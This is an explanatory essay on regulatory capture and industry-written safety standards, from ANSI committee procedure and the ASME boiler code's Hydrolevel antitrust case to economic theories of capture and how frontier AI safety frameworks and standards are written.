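# Regulatory capture and industry-written safety standards, from boilers to AI codes

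## Who writes safety standards and how they become binding

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry steers rules, or the bodies that make and enforce them, away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about how common it is and how to recognise it. Safety standards are a natural place to look for it, because the companies that must follow a standard often help to write it. Manufacturers' engineers have sat on the committees that set requirements for steam boilers, electrical wiring and infant products, and the companies that build the most powerful AI systems now help to write rules for those systems. Some critics of these arrangements think the rules come out too lax, while others think they come out strict in ways that happen to keep competitors off the market.

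### What a safety standard contains

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defines a standard as an agreed way of doing something, such as designing a product or carrying out an activity. A safety standard is meant to keep people from harm, and usually combines requirements with test methods that show whether a product meets them. Lawyers also use "standard" for an open-ended duty such as "drive reasonably", but a safety standard is specific enough that a firm can know whether it complies before it sells anything.

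Requirements can specify a product's design or its performance. For a household ladder, a design requirement might be that the rungs are oak and at least three centimetres thick. A performance requirement might be that each rung can carry 150 kilograms for one minute without cracking, which leaves the choice of material to the maker. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal rulemaking, tells American agencies to prefer performance requirements where feasible, and notes that many standards mix the two kinds (OMB, 2016).

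The choice matters a good deal for capture. Anyone with a ruler can check the oak rule, but it bars aluminium ladders however strong they are, which benefits makers of oak ladders. The performance rule allows aluminium, but the outcome then depends on the test. Somebody has to choose the 150 kilograms and the one minute, and decide whether to test a new ladder or one that has stood in a damp shed for ten years. Some hazards also have no agreed measure. Mueller and Yoo put much of AI in that group because its risks vary so widely with use.

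### How a committee writes a standard

A standards body is a private or semi-private organisation whose committees write technical standards. American examples include ASME (originally the American Society of Mechanical Engineers), ASTM and the American Petroleum Institute. The main European ones are CEN and CENELEC. These bodies usually write voluntary consensus standards, which are agreed by a committee of interested parties and bind nobody until a law, contract or insurer requires them.

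In the United States a private organisation, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), accredits standards bodies and audits them against common rules. ANSI (2025) requires a body that wants to write or revise a standard to publish a notice first and give outsiders 30 days to comment. If someone objects that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing American standard, the body must arrange a meeting with the affected groups within 90 days. The meeting's outcome is not normally binding, but the body must report it.

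A committee then works on the draft. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and the body may not make a vote conditional on membership of any organisation. The body sorts committee members into interest categories, and must at least consider producers, users and a general-interest group. It can add others, such as consumers, labour, insurers or regulators. On a safety committee, the traditional test of balance is that no category holds more than a third of the seats; on other committees a category may hold up to half. The cap is not strict. ANSI can approve a different formula, a body that fails the test has to look for more members, and nobody has to check whether one interest dominates the work unless an interested party complains in writing.

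The body next publishes the draft for comment. It must try to resolve each objection, reply in writing with reasons, and put any that remain unresolved to the committee, whose members may then change their votes. Consensus does not require unanimity, and each body sets its own threshold. In ANSI's example, a majority of the committee must vote and at least two-thirds of those voting must approve.

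Suppose a committee of 30 includes ten producers, the most the one-third cap allows. If all 30 vote, this threshold requires 20 approvals, so the producers can block a draft with one ally but not alone. If only 16 vote and none abstains, 11 approvals are enough, so the same ten producers and one ally can pass a draft. Much therefore depends on which members read the draft and vote.

A party with a procedural complaint can appeal, first to the standards body and then to ANSI. ANSI's review board mainly checks that the body followed its procedures, but it must refuse a standard it finds contrary to the public interest. It gives this full review to standards with unresolved objections. A standard that drew no objections can be approved administratively, so a weak standard that nobody outside the industry noticed may get the least scrutiny.

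When a manufacturer writes to ask whether a published standard permits an unusual product, the body that maintains the standard issues an official interpretation. Only that body may do this; ANSI may not. In the 1970s, an interpretation of ASME's boiler code badly hurt one maker of boiler safety devices. A standards body must also revise or reaffirm each standard within five years or face its withdrawal as an American National Standard. After ten years without either step, withdrawal is automatic.

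Not all standards bodies work like this. Mueller and Yoo note that some are consortia made up mostly of companies, and that each has its own rules on who participates and who votes.

Employers or sponsors, rather than standards bodies, generally pay committee members' salaries and travel. ANSI therefore has standards bodies classify members by the business interests of the employer or sponsor they represent, and requires disclosure of outside funding. A consultant whose attendance is funded by a manufacturer should count as a producer. ANSI also forbids "undue financial barriers" to participation, but this rule does not cover travel or lost working time. Large companies can employ specialists who work only on standards and who, as Mueller and Yoo describe, answer every proposal and submit many of their own, while a consumer charity can seldom spare one person. OMB asks agencies to consider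 such barriers, including fees, before they rely on a standard.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The most direct way for a private standard to become binding is incorporation by reference. A government agency cites the standard by title and edition in a regulation, and the standard's text becomes law without appearing in the regulation. The Administrative Conference of the United States reported in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012) that American agencies had issued thousands of such regulations. The practice keeps regulations shorter and gives agencies expertise they would otherwise have to hire.

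When an agency incorporates a private standard into law, the standards body often holds the copyright, so a citizen who wants to read the law may have to buy it, though some bodies offer free read-only copies. The agency must also cite a fixed edition. When the committee revises its standard, the old text remains law until the agency amends the regulation, which can require a new round of public notice and comment. This prevents a private committee from changing federal law by its own ballot, but it also means outdated requirements can stay in force. Some agencies therefore don't penalise firms that follow a newer edition at least as good as the old one.

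The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act* of 1995, signed on 7 March 1996 according to the Environmental Protection Agency, directs US federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. Agencies must also consult these bodies, and take part in their work when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. Under OMB's Circular A-119, a qualifying body must have openness, balance, due process, an appeals procedure and decisions by general agreement. The circular defines balance as involving a broad range of parties with no single interest dominating, but sets no numerical cap like ANSI's.

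An agency that finds a private standard too weak may still lawfully write another, because OMB counts a standard as impractical if it would be inadequate or ineffectual for the agency's purpose. The agency must then report its reasons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, compiles these reports, most recently in its *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025). An agency that accepts a weak private standard must explain the choice in the rulemaking but does not have to file such a report. The pressure to accept private standards is probably mild for an agency with strong engineers of its own, but it may decide the outcome for an agency without them.

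The European Union gets a similar result through the presumption of conformity. EU product law typically sets broad essential requirements, such as that a machine must not expose its operator to avoidable danger, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the technical detail. Once the Commission cites the resulting harmonised standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities must presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Using the standard is voluntary in law but nearly compulsory in practice, because a manufacturer that proves compliance another way must build a technical case from nothing, with no assurance that an authority will accept it.

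Private parties can also make a standard binding. An insurer can refuse to cover a building, or charge more, unless its equipment meets the standard. A buyer can write the standard into a purchase contract, so that a supplier who departs from it is in breach. Governments do this too, and the American preference for consensus standards covers agencies' purchases as well as their regulations.

Standards also affect firms through the courts. When an injured person sues for negligence, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can use an industry standard to judge that. Mueller and Yoo point out that a firm's compliance can be evidence of reasonableness, in claims of defective design as well as negligence, though it does not decide the case. Falling short of the standard can likewise count against a firm. A lax standard can therefore do harm even where no regulator has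 adopted it, because a careless firm can cite its compliance in its defense. A firm that publicly claims to follow a standard when it does not may also face action for deception, which the Federal Trade Commission polices in the United States.

### Why let industry write the rules, and what goes wrong

The strongest reason for industry to write safety standards is its knowledge. The people who build a product have usually seen it fail and know which fixes work in practice. Mueller and Yoo, who defend private standards for AI, doubt that government could ever match this expertise. They cite private-sector salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs and argue that a few generalists in an agency could not cover every use of AI, from medicine to driving.

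They make four further claims. Standards bodies can move faster than agencies, whose rulemaking involves notice periods, impact analyses and reviews that may take years. The state saves money, because central oversight and enforcement across the many firms that build or use AI would be expensive. Firms comply more willingly with rules they helped to write, so they may change their practices where an imposed rule would get only superficial compliance. Rival standards can compete, so that users pick the better one. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect household devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had more range, and a regulator choosing between them early might have chosen wrongly.

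Mueller and Yoo do not claim that this arrangement is ideal, but, following the economist Harold Demsetz, they object to comparing a real institution with an imaginary perfect one. Regulators face lobbying too, so having a government agency draft the standards does not remove the imbalance in influence. The paper cites a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the EPA as public-interest groups did.

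The claim that committees write standards faster than agencies looks like the weakest of these claims. A committee that gives notice, takes comments, answers objections in writing and hears appeals goes through much the same steps as an agency, and skipping them removes the safeguards that justify trusting it.

The engineer who knows how a product fails often works for the company that would pay for the remedy. This matters even when everyone acts in good faith. A committee member who knows what a stricter test would cost can describe that cost in detail, while the people the test would protect are mostly absent and could not check the figures even if they attended. Mueller and Yoo concede that industry participants may use their superior knowledge for their own ends, and that a large firm may shape a standard to raise smaller rivals' costs.

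Mueller and Yoo answer that industry is not a single bloc. In AI, chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application companies want different things and can check one another. This is a good reply to the worry that standards will shut out rivals, provided those rivals help write them. It is much weaker where every company involved would save money by the same omission. The Wi-Fi example has a similar limit, because firms adopt a compatibility standard to sell more products, whereas a safety standard can cost a firm money and benefit somebody else. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this problem for standards against algorithmic bias, which may bring a company no early return. They rely on the threat of regulation, legal liability and public anger to provide the incentive, so their case for private standards depends on a government able to step in.

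They also propose changes to the committees, including supporting under-represented groups and requiring consensus within each group of participants instead of across the whole committee. On the committee of 30 above, the consensus requirement would give consumers a veto that no producer majority could override, and it would give producers a veto too.

### Terms from artificial intelligence

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

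Since 2017 a joint committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC has issued dozens of AI standards, which Mueller and Yoo describe as mostly concerned with terminology and management. A management standard sets out how an organisation should run itself, for instance who reviews a risk assessment, and a company can fully meet it without its model passing any particular safety test. CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act.

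In a safety framework, a frontier AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the framework itself, without a balanced committee or a ballot, and can revise it when it chooses unless a law or contract provides otherwise. The leading developers also have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which works on shared safety practices that describe its own members' conduct.

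## How economists and political scientists explain regulatory capture

Early academic work on capture dealt with government commissions rather than the private committees that write technical standards. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that commissions go through a life cycle. Public anger at an industry pushes legislators to create a commission. The new commission is energetic but inexperienced, and the companies it faces have better lawyers. Then the public loses interest. With few allies left outside the industry, the commission settles into routine and comes to see the industry's health as its own responsibility. By the end of the cycle, it mostly protects the firms already in the market.

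Bernstein drew on an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. He wrote that the supervision was almost entirely nominal and that it satisfied the public's demand for control. He also expected the Commission, as it aged, to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the Commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

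The life cycle also leaves a puzzle, which is why the public loses interest when the industry doesn't.

### Why five firms can out-lobby 100 million people

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a change to a safety rule would save each of five firms $20 million and cost each of 100 million people $2. The firms would gain $100 million and the public would lose $200 million, leaving the country $100 million worse off.

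Suppose a successful lobbying campaign would bring each of five firms $20 million. If the campaign costs $10 million, any one firm could pay for all of it and still end up $10 million ahead. If it costs $30 million, no firm will pay for it alone, but the five can split the bill at $6 million each. With so few firms, the others will notice if one doesn't pay, and a firm that pulls out risks making the campaign fail.

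Members of the public could match a $10 million campaign by giving ten cents each. But one person's ten cents makes no visible difference, and someone who keeps the money gets the same protection if the others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Most people will never learn about the proposal, since an evening spent reading the draft is worth more to them than the $2 at stake. The officials writing the rule therefore hear from five firms and almost nobody else, though the public stands to lose twice what the firms would gain.

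Olson's argument is about which groups can organise easily, and it doesn't mean that industry always wins. An industry of 10,000 small firms also has a free-rider problem, and some of industry's opponents have large individual stakes, such as an insurer that pays for fires caused by faulty heaters.

### Stigler's market for regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, used this imbalance to explain why regulation exists. According to ProMarket (2022), his interest grew out of a study of electric utilities with Claire Friedland, in which they found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers. At first he thought regulation was mostly ineffective, but he gave up that view as evidence accumulated, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire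 regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

He described something like a market in which industries seek favours that depend on the state's power to compel people: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products, and price-fixing. An industry usually prefers control over entry to cash, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. He explained American oil import quotas this way, saying they cost consumers at least $5 billion a year although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry as much. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. His example closest to safety standards was the building trade unions, which had used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials.

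Politicians supply these favours in return for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies. The voters who mildly dislike each favour don't form a coalition that could protect the representative, because few of them know or care about any particular favour.

Stigler tested the theory on truck weight limits. By the early 1930s every American state restricted the size and weight of trucks, which were starting to take freight from the railroads. Stigler expected farmers who owned trucks to want high limits. He expected railroads to fight hardest for low limits where their average haul was short, because trucks competed best over short distances. He also expected the public to accept heavier trucks where the roads could bear them.

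The pattern across states broadly fitted Stigler's theory. For four-wheel trucks, every extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. The three factors together accounted for half the variation in limits between 48 states for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler describes all three factors as statistically significant, but his table does not support this for road quality and six-wheel trucks. States with long average rail hauls may also have been large and thinly populated, which could have given them their own reasons for allowing heavy trucks.

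George Stigler's most convincing evidence is that Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Serving two stations doesn't make a truck more damaging to roads, but it does let the truck compete with the railroad between them.

Stigler's other test was of occupational licensing laws, which make it a crime to practise a trade without a licence. He expected occupations to win licensing earlier in states where their members were more numerous and more concentrated in cities, since both should help them organise. Across 11 occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, nine of the 22 relationships he estimated were statistically significant, all in the direction he predicted. Some of the other 13 went in the opposite direction.

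The licensing data also don't show whether the demand for licensing came from a profession that wanted fewer competitors or a public that wanted protection from quacks. City dwellers probably know less about the doctor they are choosing than villagers do, so public demand for protection might also have come first from the cities. ProMarket calls the empirical analysis crude, and Stigler claimed only "a modicum" of additional support for his theory from his comparison of licensed and unlicensed occupations.

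### Politicians who need more than one group

In Stigler's account, an industry can seem to get whatever regulation it pays for. Sam Peltzman, also a Chicago economist, modified this view in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a politician sets the regulated price to win the most combined support from producers, who like high profits, and consumers, who like low prices.

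Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and people buy 30 − *p* million units at a price of *p* dollars. The industry's profit in millions is then (*p* − 10)(30 − *p*), which peaks at $100 million when the price is $20. If the politician lowers the price to $19, profit falls by only $1 million, while buyers gain $10.5 million. Even a politician very friendly to the industry may find that cut worth making. At a price of $10, the industry earns nothing. Raising the price to $11 gives it $19 million and costs buyers $19.5 million. Those amounts are nearly equal, but the industry will notice its gain far more than any single buyer notices a loss, so the politician has reason to raise the price. The regulated price should end up between $10 and $20, where the support gained from a bit more profit equals the support lost from a slightly higher price.

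If safety rules follow the same logic, industry influence should seldom remove every protection. Protections that are cheap for firms and visible to the public would be the most likely to survive, while an expensive test for a slow or hidden hazard would be more vulnerable.

Peltzman later doubted how far the theory extends to rules of this kind. Quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he says that it fits trucking and occupational licences but does not easily explain the "social regulation" that was spreading as Stigler wrote, especially environmental rules. Many of those rules imposed large costs on industries that had not asked for them.

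The political scientist James Q. Wilson proposed a scheme that allows for such rules. In the late 1970s, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies to test theories of this kind, chiefly capture theory, which he thought misguided. The resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few or on many.

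| | A few benefit | Many benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as railroads and truckers did | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public, as with limits on factory pollution |
| **Many pay** | Client politics: the beneficiaries meet little opposition, as with a licence that limits who may cut hair | Majoritarian politics: broad public opinion matters most, as with state pensions |

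Olson's five firms are a case of client politics. A strict safety rule usually belongs under entrepreneurial politics, because a few manufacturers pay for it and a large public benefits. Passing such a rule takes a campaigner, a scandal or a disaster, which may be why safety laws so often follow accidents. Someone then has to write the detailed requirements, perhaps in committees over several years. By then the public has usually lost interest, but the manufacturers still have a strong reason to attend. A law can therefore pass against an industry's wishes and still leave the industry with most of the influence over its technical content.

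### The regulator who knows more than the legislature

Stigler's examples mostly came from legislatures, which passed the trucking and licensing laws themselves. An agency adds another problem because it learns things about firms that the legislature doesn't know. Laffont and Tirole modeled this problem in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991).

Suppose a regulator obtains a report showing that a firm's costs are lower than the firm claims. If the legislature sees the report, it will cut its payment to the firm by, say, $30 million, so the firm would spend up to $30 million to keep the report hidden. The firm cannot openly hand over cash, so it has to offer a disguised favour, such as a job after the regulator leaves office. Such a favour costs the firm more than it is worth to the regulator. If the firm spends $1.20 for each dollar of value the regulator receives, the regulator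 can get at most $25 million for staying silent ($30 million ÷ 1.2).

The legislature can therefore prevent the bribe by paying the regulator 25 for an honest report. To offer even 26, the firm would have to spend 31.2, which is more than the report would cost it. The legislature saves 30, so it comes out 5 ahead. At exactly 25 the regulator is indifferent, so the reward needs to be slightly higher. If favours become harder to arrange, so that each unit costs the firm 1.5, the required reward falls to 20.

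The legislature can also make silence less valuable by letting the firm keep only a small part of any cost saving. Hiding the report might then be worth just 12, and a reward of 10 would be enough. But the firm would also have little reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole find that the threat of capture pushes governments towards such "low-powered" contracts. They also find that an interest group has more power when it gains from the legislature being uninformed than when it gains from the legislature being well informed.

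A reward for hiding a report, whatever its form, works only if the regulator has the report. In safety regulation, the manufacturer often runs the tests and keeps the results, so the regulator may have no report to reveal or hide.

### Capture without a bribe

Firms know more than regulators, which gives them an advantage, as it does on committees, even when the regulators are trying to serve the public. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, describe Nolan McCarty's work on this problem in complex industries. McCarty argues that relying on industry for information may still be the best option if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

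Regulators can also have too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for cases where firms gain control over a rule by swamping the agency with technical material, all of which may be accurate. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive, and the law does little to limit the volume. A company can submit thousands of pages and then sue over a point the agency failed to answer. Public-interest groups don't have the resources to read it all, so they drop out, and the agency ends up negotiating only with the parties that remain.

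James Kwak, another legal scholar, describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook. They may identify with its people, look up to them, or spend their working lives among them. Such officials believe that giving the industry what it wants is the best way to serve the public. Luigi Zingales, an economist, raises a similar worry about academics, whose advice regulators treat as neutral even though the researchers may depend on industry for data or consulting work. Firms can also use threats, and in some models the regulator would like to act for the public but fears the lawsuits or political attacks that would follow.

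Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how sincere campaigners can help businesses get regulations that benefit them. Baptists support laws that close liquor shops on Sundays because they want less drinking, and bootleggers support them because they want a day without legal competitors. A politician can cite the Baptists' reasons for the law while accepting the bootleggers' money. The equivalent in safety standards is a strict requirement that safety campaigners want for good reasons and that one group of manufacturers already meets. For example, safety campaigners and makers of oak ladders might both ask for thick oak rungs. The makers' profit wouldn't prove the requirement is bad, but it would be a reason to check whether a load test would protect people equally well.

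### The charge that people allege capture too easily

Capture can happen by so many routes that an observer can find signs of it almost anywhere. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls the idea "much-abused" and asks for more rigour. Carpenter and Moss make the same complaint at length and trace part of the problem to Stigler, who proposed working out a regulation's true purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so an analyst who looks for winners will always find them.

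Carpenter and Moss use the example of federal limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they now valued the rule because its cost kept newcomers out. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public supports them.

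In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers treated this as a classic case of established stations shutting out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the historical record and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had put improper pressure on the Commission. Every major group, including listeners and equipment manufacturers, supported the decision because it held down costs and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

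People who allege capture also tend to recommend less regulation, as Stigler's followers often did. Dickinson (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He cites Olson and Stigler to argue that technology-specific rules will probably favour companies like Google and Facebook, and he prefers to rely on general law such as liability for harm. The theory gives grounds for suspicion, but it can't establish that a particular AI rule was shaped to favour industry, or that the public would be better off without it.

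### What Carpenter and Moss count as capture

Carpenter and Moss answer the objection with a stricter version of the usual definition. The industry must have steered the rules, or their application, on purpose and by its own actions, and must have done so consistently or repeatedly. An industry that simply benefits from a rule has not captured it, because the benefit might come from coincidence, official error, or a rule that serves the public and happens to suit the industry too.

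They then call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public is worse off. Suppose a rule would bring benefits worth 100 at a cost of 60, for a net gain of 40. If industry influence reduces that gain by 25, the public still gains 15, and the capture is weak. If it reduces the gain by 50, the public loses 10, and the capture is strong. A smaller distortion can also make capture strong if the rule's net gain is small. For a rule with benefits of 65 and costs of 60, a distortion of 10 is enough.

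Weak capture is a reason to repair a rule, while strong capture can justify scrapping it. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare, and ProMarket concludes that capture alone seldom justifies dismantling a whole regulatory regime.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two kinds of capture. Entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler had in mind, uses rules to keep competitors out of a market. Weakening capture, which they call "corrosive", makes rules laxer than the public interest requires, and they think it has become the more common kind in recent decades. Where weakening capture is strong, abolishing the regulation would give the industry more of what it wanted, so they suggest replacing it with a better one.

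Economists and political scientists expect firms to unite more easily behind weaker rules than behind barriers to entry. Weaker rules cut costs for nearly every firm in an industry, whereas an entry barrier sets some firms against others. A single standard can both weaken safety and keep out new firms, for instance by requiring a material that only established manufacturers use and setting too lenient a test for it.

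### The capture test

Carpenter and Moss set a standard of proof with three parts. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. They should show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest. And they should show that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. The capture test puts this as four questions:

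1. What rule would have served the public?
2. What did the industry do?
3. Did the rule move as a result?
4. Does another explanation fit as well?

The first question comes from their demand for a definite account of the public interest. The second and third cover action, intent and the shift in policy. The fourth comes from the causal part of their standard and makes explicit the check that was missing from the radio story.

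Stigler's claim about truck limits does fairly well on this test in Texas and Louisiana. A limit based on road damage would have treated trucks alike whatever stations they served, and it is hard to think of a public-interest reason for treating them differently. The evidence of what the railroads did is still thin. Stigler calls it "incontrovertible" but infers it largely from the shape of the rule. The cotton dust claim fails the second question, because the large firms' only reported action was to stop asking for changes. It also fails the fourth. The radio claim fails the same two questions, on much stronger evidence.

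*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book in the New Rambler Review, calls their definition exceptionally demanding and notes that perhaps no case satisfies it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest to a fully demonstrated case, but even there they find proof of industry action elusive. They accept that their standard may miss real cases, because firms seldom write down an intention to weaken a rule at the public's expense. Sometimes the missing evidence is in company files that only a lawsuit or an inquiry would open. Without it, the remaining evidence may support a narrower claim, for example that a rule was too weak and that manufacturers had argued for the weaker version.

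Standards committees make the second question harder. Manufacturers sit on them by design, so their presence alone doesn't answer it. The useful evidence is which proposals they made, which they blocked, and what they knew at the time. The third question requires comparing the final text with an alternative, such as a surviving earlier draft, a stricter rule then in force in another country, or a different limit that independent experts had recommended. Without one, it is easy to judge a committee by what people learned only after the accident.

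## Boilers and electrical conduit: standards used to shut out competitors

Steam boilers drove America's factories, riverboats and locomotives in the nineteenth century, and they often exploded. Pressure keeps the water in a boiler liquid well above its normal boiling point. If the metal shell tears, the pressure drops and a lot of that water turns to steam almost at once, with enough force to bring down a building. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,000 people.

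The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers against explosion and inspected them. Hartford had to pay when a boiler it had passed blew up, so it had a strong reason to look for cracks. It was an exception to Olson's argument because it was a single organised party with a large stake in safety. But it inspected only boilers whose owners bought its policies.

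On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules in 1907, and other states began writing their own. Manufacturers now faced building the same boiler differently for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write one code, and published the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915. The public benefited, and so did manufacturers, who could sell one design in many states. By 1982, 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted the code, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

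Boiler explosions that kill dozens of people are now rare, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the code. Early counts are rough, including the often-quoted estimate of 10,000 explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910, and comparisons with later figures depend on whether a burst tube counts as an explosion. The number of boilers in use also changed as factories began buying electricity instead of making their own steam. Steel improved over the same decades, and Hartford had been inspecting boilers for almost 50 years before the code existed. The code also dealt mainly with new boilers, so old ones stayed in service long after a state adopted it.

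A better test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late. Even without that comparison, the code probably deserves some of the credit, along with the insurers and the state inspectors who enforced it. It is still a good example of industry engineers writing a rule that protected the public. A well-funded insurer was among those with the most to lose from a weak rule.

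### A letter about a rival's device

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode, so the code requires a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel before the water gets dangerously low. The rule in force in 1971 required the device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, a tube on the boiler that shows the water level.

McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs for decades. M&M's cutoff used a float that sank with the water and tripped a switch. Hydrolevel, a small company that entered the market in the mid-1960s, sold a fixed probe that cut the fuel when the water dropped below it. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so the level at the probe can dip briefly even when the boiler has plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a short time delay so that these dips wouldn't shut the boiler down.

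In early 1971 an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched from M&M to Hydrolevel. Eugene Mitchell, M&M's vice president for sales, thought he could protect his sales if ASME ruled that a time delay violated the code, according to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995), a teaching case for engineering students. His colleague John James, vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code, had played a leading role in writing the rule. James suggested talking to the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and the three men had dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago that spring.

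Hardin was an executive vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurer that had done much for boiler safety. By 1971 the conglomerate ITT owned a controlling interest in Hartford, and within the year ITT also bought the manufacturer, M&M. Hardin and M&M's officer would soon be working for the same parent company.

James drafted a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the rule, and Hardin suggested changes. The letter went to ASME in April under Mitchell's name and did not mention Hydrolevel. W. Bradford Hoyt, the ASME employee who handled such letters, passed it as usual to the chairman of the relevant subcommittee, who was Hardin. ASME's procedures let a chairman answer without consulting his subcommittee if he treated the answer as "unofficial". Hardin wrote the reply, and Hoyt signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery on 29 April 1971.

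Hardin replied that the cutoff had to act immediately when the water reached the lowest visible part of the glass, and that with a time delay there was no positive assurance that the water wouldn't fall to a dangerous level. The appeals court that later heard the case pointed out that the second statement does not follow from the first. If the water falls one centimetre a minute after the supply fails and the device waits 30 seconds, the water drops half a centimetre during the delay. A probe mounted one centimetre above the bottom of the glass would still cut the fuel in time.

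M&M instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the ASME code. Hydrolevel learned of this months later from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. On 9 June the full committee replied that the code did not forbid time delays. But it also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier letter and ended with a warning, suggested by James, that the delay must end before the water fell out of sight. The warning was accurate, but it can't have helped Hydrolevel convince customers that its product was safe.

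Customers continued to doubt the device. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that all ASME's officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the inquiry. His role became public in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Hydrolevel sued M&M's parent, Hartford and ASME within months. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold everything but the lawsuit for salvage value.

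### Who is liable when a volunteer misuses a committee

M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME refused to settle because its officials believed it had done nothing wrong. The jury put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and tripled the remaining $2.5 million, as antitrust law requires, for a total of $7.5 million. An appeals court found the damages excessive. A second jury set them at $1.1 million, or $3.3 million when tripled. After lawyers claimed more than $4 million in fees, the case ended at $4.75 million, according to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp*.

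By then the Supreme Court had ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable, though only five justices agreed on the reasoning. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for those five that an organisation is liable for antitrust violations its agents commit with apparent authority, which means that outsiders reasonably believe the agent speaks for the organisation. Hardin chaired a subcommittee and was answering a question about its part of the code. Customers believed the letter because ASME's name was on it, whatever his motives were.

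ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved Hardin's conduct or if he had meant to benefit the society. Blackmun replied that an approval requirement would reward a standards body for knowing as little as possible about what its volunteers did, and that the harm to a competitor is the same whether the volunteer meant to help ASME or his employer. The majority thought ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse, and that the threat of damages would make it try to do so.

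Chief Justice Warren Burger, the sixth vote, agreed with the result but not the new rule. He would have upheld the verdict solely because the trial judge had given the jury roughly the narrower rule ASME wanted, and the jury had found against ASME anyway.

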